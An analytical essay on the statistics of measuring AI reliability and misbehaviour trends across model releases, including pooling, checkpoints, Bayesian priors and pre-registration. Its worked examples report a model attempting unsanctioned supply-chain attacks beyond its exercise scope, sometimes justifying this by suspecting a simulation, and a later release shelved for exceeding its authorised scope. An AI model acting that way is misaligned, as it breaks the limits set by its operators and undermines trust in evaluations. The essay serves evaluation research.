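More recent system cards give reasons to doubt that Claude models improve steadily on every measure. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) judged Mythos 5, released in June, roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind the older Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated.

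### Fifteen models on one time axis

Plotting models from several developers by release date can give a longer series. Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months up to mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task of GAIA and of the corrected τ-bench. Their overall reliability score averages consistency across repeated runs, robustness to altered conditions, and predictability, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. The three developers' models clustered together.

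Within the small overall gain, calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success rates) improved noticeably, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the rest could still score highly. Their separate safety analysis on τ-bench is closer to a misbehaviour rate, and there the newest leading models broke rules such as verifying a customer's identity much less often. Severe violations were rare, and five runs of 26 tasks give only 130 runs per model, which is too few to measure rare events well. A model with no severe violations in 130 runs could still have a true rate of 2.3%.

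Pooling releases from several developers increases statistical power. With 15 points, a straight line has to explain only about 26% of the variation to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, compared with about 90% with four points. If developers' models improved together, pooling could reveal the trend years before any single developer had enough releases to show it.

However, a pooled trend describes the models on the market, and its slope need not match any developer's progress. Suppose one developer's models always fail 20 times per 1,000 episodes and another's always fail 10 times. The first developer released models in months 0, 6 and 12, and the second in months 12, 18 and 24. The count test on all six gives z = −2.45 (one-sided p = 0.007), although neither developer improved. A changing mix of models can have the same effect. The study's earliest models include the small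 Claude 3 Haiku, and its latest include Claude Opus 4.7. Two of the 15 points are GPT-5.2 at different reasoning settings, so they are not independent releases.

The pooled data therefore cannot be used to test whether the corrections to one system are working, but they are evidence against the claim that reliability improves automatically as models become more capable.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

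In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident and every legitimate approach had failed. They counted how often a model went beyond the exercise and tried to plant malicious code in an outside open-source project. Nothing in the simulation could reach a real system, and AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

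AISI used about 90 scenarios to cover the full range and ran each one five times. The five runs are not independent, but even if they carried no more information than one, the comparison would be about 26 failures in 90 against 6 in 90, which gives a z of 3.9. The odds of an attack were six times higher for Astra, and the difference would stay significant at the one-sided 5% level for any c below about 0.7.

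AISI tested GPT-5.5 on only some of the scenarios. Without it, only two releases remain, which can show a difference but not a trend. If its rate is included anyway, the rates rise from each release to the next, and the rank test gives a p-value of 0.17, the lowest possible with three releases.

The comparison is also sensitive to the wording of the instructions. On ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early tests, the model carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. This cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 12, twice the factor separating the two releases. The published comparison gave both models the same instructions, so the added sentence does not explain the gap, but nobody knows whether the gap would be as large with the clearer instructions.

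Astra may also have been more likely to suspect that it was in a simulation. Signs of a simulation appeared more often in its reasoning than in its predecessors', and it sometimes cited them to justify attacking. AISI could not determine how much of the increase this explains. Some of the increase may reflect skill instead of willingness. Many runs ended when the model failed to get past a simulated CAPTCHA while creating a fake account, so a more capable model would complete more attacks even if it were no more willing to attempt them.

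OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. If Sol had the same number of tasks, the count test gives z = −3.77 in Astra's favour. With c = 0.3, z is −1.56 (p = 0.06). Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, although the total fell.

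Both results can be right, because a broad sample of ordinary tasks measures something different from a set of scenarios built to provoke one kind of attack. A growth curve for "misbehaviour" would have to average them, and the average would depend on how many tasks of each kind the analyst included. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

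A steadily improving curve cannot represent a reversal like the one AISI measured. Suppose the running example of 20, 14, 11 and 7 failures had a fifth release with 32 failures, worse by the same factor as Astra. The count test for all five gives z = +1.31, which is not significant in either direction. The best power law has an exponent of 1.02, meaning no trend, and predicts about 17 failures for every release. The fit test decisively rejects this power law, with a chi-square statistic of 22 on 3 degrees of freedom. An analyst who ran only the trend test would report no change, even though the failure rate had fallen by two-thirds and then more than quadrupled.

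### GPT-6.1 Astra, the missing release

Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether safeguards would suffice for future models. Neither account gives a failure rate, so the case doesn't provide even one data point for a trend test.

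OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. A table of public releases would go straight from 6 to 6.2, and leaving out the model that did badly would affect any later analysis.

Shelving an unsafe model is the right decision, but it makes the released models a selected sample. In the extreme case, a developer would withhold every candidate with a higher measured failure rate than the last release, so the published rates would fall at every step. Four releases would then always give a rank-test p-value of 0.042, and five would give 0.008, even if the candidates never improved and their scores varied only through noise. Evidence of growth would have to come from a new evaluation of each released model after the decision to ship it, or from a record that includes the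 withheld models.

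## Getting more evidence: reruns, checkpoints and several developers

An analyst has more data if the record includes withheld models as well as public releases. A developer can also rerun old models, test intermediate checkpoints, pool its results with other developers' or borrow information from earlier programmes. Each method has drawbacks, and most add an assumption that may be wrong.

### Rerunning old models on the current suite

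Growth models generally assume that fixes are the only thing that changes between tests, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of the Pentagon's methods. In the review's example, engineers test a system at low temperatures, repair it, and then test it at high temperatures. Its measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. A system can also run much longer between failures in laboratory tests than in later field tests. The Council therefore warns against merging data from substantially different test conditions.

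AI developers can avoid this problem more easily than engine makers, because they can store an old model's weights and run it again with today's prompts, tools and grader. Suppose a developer has tested three releases on its current suite and still has two older models. Rerunning the two older models on that suite gives a series of five. The smallest possible p-value in the rank test then drops from 0.17 to 0.008. If the failure rate falls by 20% per release, the count test needs about 62 failures in total instead of 190.

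The main drawback of reruns is the extra episodes they require. Outside analysts may also lose access to a model when its developer retires it. A less obvious problem is that newer models may have trained on prompts from a published suite, while the older models finished training before it appeared. The newer models would then do better on those prompts than on others. Writing fresh prompts after the newest model's training data cutoff, and running every release on them, avoids this problem.

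### Checkpoints between releases

A developer can also test the checkpoints it saved between releases. With three checkpoints between each pair of neighbouring releases, four releases give 13 data points. The extra points show whether the failure rate fell gradually or in one step. A chi-square test of the power law also has 11 degrees of freedom instead of 2, provided each point has at least five expected failures.

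However, checkpoints make a steady trend harder to detect with the same number of episodes, because the count test gets most of its power from the difference between the earliest and latest models, and checkpoints move episodes towards the middle of the series. Spreading the same exposure evenly over the 13 points raises the number of failures needed to detect the trend by about 43%.

Neighbouring checkpoints also share almost all their training, so their failure rates are correlated. Suppose training does not tend to reduce failures, but each stage adds a random side effect that is equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate, and all later checkpoints inherit it. The chance that six checkpoints improve at every step is then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The rank test gives a p-value of 1 in 720 for the same result because the test assumes all orders are equally likely. With more checkpoints,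 the false-alarm rate of a one-sided rank test rises towards 50%.

Resampling methods can allow for some of this correlation. Lindqvist describes tests for a trend in the gaps between failures when neighbouring gaps are related. One version fits a model in which each gap depends on earlier ones, and another resamples whole blocks of consecutive gaps to preserve the dependence within them. Both did fairly well in simulations. The same idea could work for checkpoints, but a dozen checkpoints would give only a few blocks to resample.

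Repeating the correction process from the same starting model with different random seeds may be a better use of the same compute. Each run counts as one observation. If five independent runs all end with a lower failure rate than they started with, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. This is evidence that the process works on that starting model, a narrower claim than growth across releases.

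### Combining several developers' releases

When analysts put models from several developers on one time axis, a change in the mix of developers can look like a trend. Ranking each developer's releases separately avoids this. If three developers each have three releases and every release improves on the one before, each series has a p-value of 1/6. If the series are independent, the combined p-value is (1/6)³, or about 0.005. It rises to 0.032 if one pair of releases within any series is out of order, and to 0.12 if there are two such pairs in total.

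The count test can combine developers in the same way. The analyst subtracts the expected sum of release numbers from the observed sum for each developer, adds the differences and divides the total by the square root of the summed variances. The table shows three invented series with equal exposure per release.

| Developer | Failures in three successive releases | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
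| A | 12, 10, 7 | −1.14 | 0.13 |
| B | 30, 22, 20 | −1.44 | 0.07 |
| C | 6, 5, 3 | −0.98 | 0.16 |
| Combined | | −2.06 | 0.020 |

The evidence is significant for the three developers combined, but not for any one of them alone. The method also correctly gives z = 0 for the earlier pair of invented developers whose models never improved, whereas putting all six releases on one axis gives z = −2.45.

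These calculations assume that the developers' results are independent, and a shared test suite can break that assumption. Suppose n developers have two releases each, and all the first releases ran on one version of a suite and all the second releases on another. If no model improved, and the change of suite affects the measured rates as much as each developer's own noise does, the chance that all n developers appear to improve is 1/(n + 1). With independent results it would be 1/2ⁿ. For ten developers, these chances are 9% and 0.1%. Running every release on one fixed version largely removes this effect, unless all the newer models have trained on its prompts.

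Shared fixes cause a different problem. If three developers adopt the same published training method and failures decline at all three, the improvement is real. But the three series reflect only one successful fix, so they provide little evidence about whether each developer's own process of finding and correcting failures works. An analyst can ask developers which major changes they made between releases and, if one method explains all three declines, treat them as one observation.

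### Logs from several systems

If each developer keeps a failure log from a long test with continual fixes, the analyst can pool the Laplace or MIL-HDBK-189 statistics. Lindqvist (2014), in *Trend testing for NHPP*, gives an example of three systems that failed three times, twice and once. Their separate Laplace statistics are 0.40, 0.16 and −0.35. The combined statistic is 0.31, with a two-sided p-value of 0.76, so there is no sign of a trend. The system with one failure still contributes, although its log would be almost useless alone.

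To combine several developers in the MIL-HDBK-189 test, the analyst adds up their values of M and their degrees of freedom. The invented log of five failures had an M of 15.6 and a one-sided p-value of 0.11. Three developers with logs like this would have a combined M of 46.7 on 30 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.026. If the developers share the same growth exponent β, all their failures also count towards the number that the test needs.

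Kvaløy and Lindqvist compared these combined tests, which let each system have its own constant rate, with versions that assume all systems share one rate. The shared-rate versions were far more powerful in simulations of five identical systems, each with five expected failures, watched over different but overlapping periods. The two versions give the same result if all the systems are watched over the same period.

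The researchers then gave the five systems different constant rates, so any rejection was a false alarm. The tests should have rejected 5% of the time.

| Failure rates of the five systems | Combined Laplace | Identical-rate Laplace | Identical-rate MIL-HDBK-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 5.0% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1 | 5.0% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
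| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 4.9% | 53.0% | 9.5% |

The combined MIL-HDBK-189 test's false-alarm rate also stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 5%. The false-alarm rates of the identical-rate tests don't rise steadily as the systems become more different, so an analyst can't easily correct for the error. Different developers' models will rarely have the same failure rate, so the combined tests are the safer choice for AI.

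Kvaløy and Lindqvist also show that pooling can reveal a trend when each log is very short. Their data cover 22 tractor engines with at most six failures each. Only one engine shows a significant trend when tested alone, about as many as chance would produce in 22 tests. The combined tests show significant deterioration, with a p-value of 0.037 for the Laplace test and 0.003 for the MIL-HDBK-189 test.

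### Borrowing from earlier programmes

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for β representing the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get an updated distribution, the posterior. The prior can come from expert judgment or similar systems, and Wilson and Fronczyk's *Bayesian Reliability* presents this as particularly valuable when testing is limited.

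Bar-Lev, Lavi and Reiser (1992), in *Bayesian Inference for the Power Law Process*, applied the method to 38 failures of a software system, the first after 115 seconds and the last after 67,344. They used a vague prior, which favours no particular value of β, so the posterior for β depends only on the number of failures and the same sum of logarithms that the MIL-HDBK-189 test uses. For the software data, the posterior is concentrated around 0.4, with a 90% interval from about 0.29 to 0.50, which is strong evidence of improvement. An earlier analysis of the same failures tried several quite different priors and got fairly similar results.

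Counts from three frozen AI releases with equal exposure carry only about half as much information about β as the same number of failures in a log with continual fixes. The table compares two analysts who see counts of 20, 14 and 11. One expects β to be about 0.6 because earlier programmes improved quickly, and the other expects no trend. Both priors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| | Expects improvement | Expects no trend |
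|---|---|---|
| β before the data | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| β after 45 failures | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Probability that β is below 1, before | over 99% | about 50% |
| Probability that β is below 1, after | over 99% | just under 80% |
| β after 9 failures in similar proportions | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The counts alone give an estimate of 0.73 with a standard error of 0.15. Forty-five failures somewhat narrow the analysts' disagreement about how fast the system is improving, but don't end it. Nine failures barely change either view. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 has as much influence as about 90 failures across three releases. Noise between releases gives the prior even more influence. If differences in setup typically shift each measured rate by 30%, the 45 failures provide only as much information as about 19 would without that noise.

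With priors this strong, the two analysts would have disagreed even after seeing all 38 software failures. The analyst who expected improvement would have estimated β at 0.47, and the one who expected no trend would have estimated 0.64. The published analyses agreed only because their priors were weak enough for the data to outweigh.

It is also hard to know which earlier programmes are relevant. *Reliability Growth Prediction* (Cates, Gibson and McLain, 1986) compiles growth data on nine avionics systems and thirty items of equipment. A prior from those data would be reasonable for a new radar, but there is little reason to think language models improve at the same rate. A developer's earlier model families are more relevant, but the developer chooses which of them to include.

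Bar-Lev and colleagues note that manufacturers often have strong prior information that a buyer will not want to use, because the buyer is testing how good the manufacturer is. The same applies to a regulator reviewing a developer's growth claim. DOT&E's *STAT Bayesian Guidance*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, recommends a sensitivity study to check how much the prior affects the result. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this more formally for language models, using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of resulting posteriors. For the three releases above, that would mean reporting that β is between 0.65 and 0.93, depending on the prior.

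### Checking progress against a plan

The Department of Defense handbook also describes the Threshold Program, a procedure for the narrower question of whether growth is behind a plan that managers fixed in advance. It needs the total test time, the goal for the mean time between failures, and the planned growth rate α, which is 1 − β. It assumes that failures follow a power law during a single test phase with continual fixes.

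In the handbook's example, the plan is to reach a mean time between failures of 70 hours by the end of 1,875 hours of testing, with α = 0.25. Managers want to check progress at 1,000 hours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate 2,500 failure histories that follow the planned curve.
2. Estimate the mean time between failures at 1,000 hours from each history.
3. Find the value that 20% of these estimates fall below, which is about 46 hours.
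4. Run the real test, estimate the mean time between failures from the first 1,000 hours, and raise a warning if it is 46 hours or less.

The planned value at 1,000 hours is 70 × (1,000/1,875)^0.25, or about 60 hours. The threshold is much lower because the plan implies only about 22 failures by then, too few for a precise estimate. A system exactly on plan has a 20% chance of triggering the warning. A system with a true value of 40 hours, a third below plan, would trigger it about 70% of the time.

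The null hypothesis is that the system is on plan, so passing the check does not show that the system is improving. A developer can also make the check easier to pass by setting a modest goal. However, the check can work with a single new release because it compares that release with the plan. Suppose a developer plans to cut failures by 30% per release from a known rate of 20 per 1,000 episodes. The target for the third release is then 9.8. If that release runs for 1,000 episodes and the warning threshold is 13 failures, a system that is on target would trigger a false alarm 19% of the time. If the true rate is still 20, the warning would come 96% of the time. A count of 12 or fewer would also be enough to reject the hypothesis that the rate is still 20, with a p-value of 0.04 or less.

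This version depends on a reliable starting rate and a stable test setup. If setups typically shift the measured rate by 30%, the false-alarm rate rises from 19% to about 25%.

### How much data to plan for

The table lists the requirements for the rank test, the MIL-HDBK-189 test and the estimate of between-release noise. All tests are one-sided at the 5% level. The noise figures assume an estimated c of 0.3 from reruns of one release, with about 21 failures on each prompt set.

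| Purpose | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Rank test, one developer, every release better than the last | 4 releases |
| Rank test, one developer, one pair out of order | 5 releases |
| Rank test, three developers, one pair out of order in total | 3 releases each |
| MIL-HDBK-189 with 80% power, β = 0.5 | 13 failures |
| MIL-HDBK-189 with 80% power, β = 0.7 | 49 failures |
| MIL-HDBK-189 with 80% power, β = 0.9 | about 560 failures |
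| Noise estimate with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.9 | 5 prompt sets |
| Noise estimate with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 0.6 | 10 prompt sets |
| Noise estimate with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 0.5 | 20 prompt sets |

The first three rows give the minimum number of releases needed for a significant result, but reaching that number doesn't guarantee one. The MIL-HDBK-189 rows apply to logs with continual fixes. Frozen releases need the count test, which has its own totals.

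For rare failures, estimating the noise can take more episodes than any other step. If a model fails twice per 1,000 episodes, collecting 21 failures on each of 20 prompt sets takes about 210,000 episodes. A developer that cannot run that many could measure c on a more common failure that uses the same prompts and grader, but it would have to assume that the noise is similar for both failures.

### Testing after every release

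A developer may rerun the trend test each time it adds a new release to the series. Suppose it runs a one-sided count test at the 5% level after each release from the second to the sixth, and announces improvement at the first significant result. If the failure rate never changes, it still has about a one in six chance of announcing improvement.

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance to test once, after a particular release. A developer that wants to test along the way can divide the 5% among its five tests. Giving each test 1% keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but the last test then needs about 62% more failures than a single test at 5% to have the same power. If the first four tests get 0.25% each and the last gets 4%, the last test needs only about 9% more. Early tests will then detect only very large improvements, but they seldom have enough data to detect smaller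 ones anyway.

When there are several milestones, the Threshold Program handbook's remedy is to calculate each later threshold only from simulated histories that passed the earlier ones.

### Choosing the evaluation after seeing the results

Developers usually run many evaluations on each release. If a developer runs ten independent evaluations on models that never improve, the chance that at least one shows a significant trend at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 evaluations it is 64%. The chance is lower if the evaluations overlap, but a published trend is still weak evidence if the developer chose it from a long list of evaluations.

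The choice of releases creates the same problem. In Anthropic's impossible-task results, leaving out the oldest model made the anti-hack trend significant.

The best remedy is to name the main evaluation, the releases and the test in writing before running anything. A developer with no single main evaluation can correct for the number of evaluations it ran. With ten evaluations, each needs a p-value below 0.005, and the rank test cannot produce one that low for a single developer with fewer than six releases.

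A developer that already has results can still pick the most interesting evaluation, write a new set of prompts for it, and rerun every release. The new results won't include the chance differences in sampling and prompts that made the evaluation stand out. But if one model did unusually well because of a lucky training run, it will do well again on the new prompts. Only later releases can show whether that improvement lasts.
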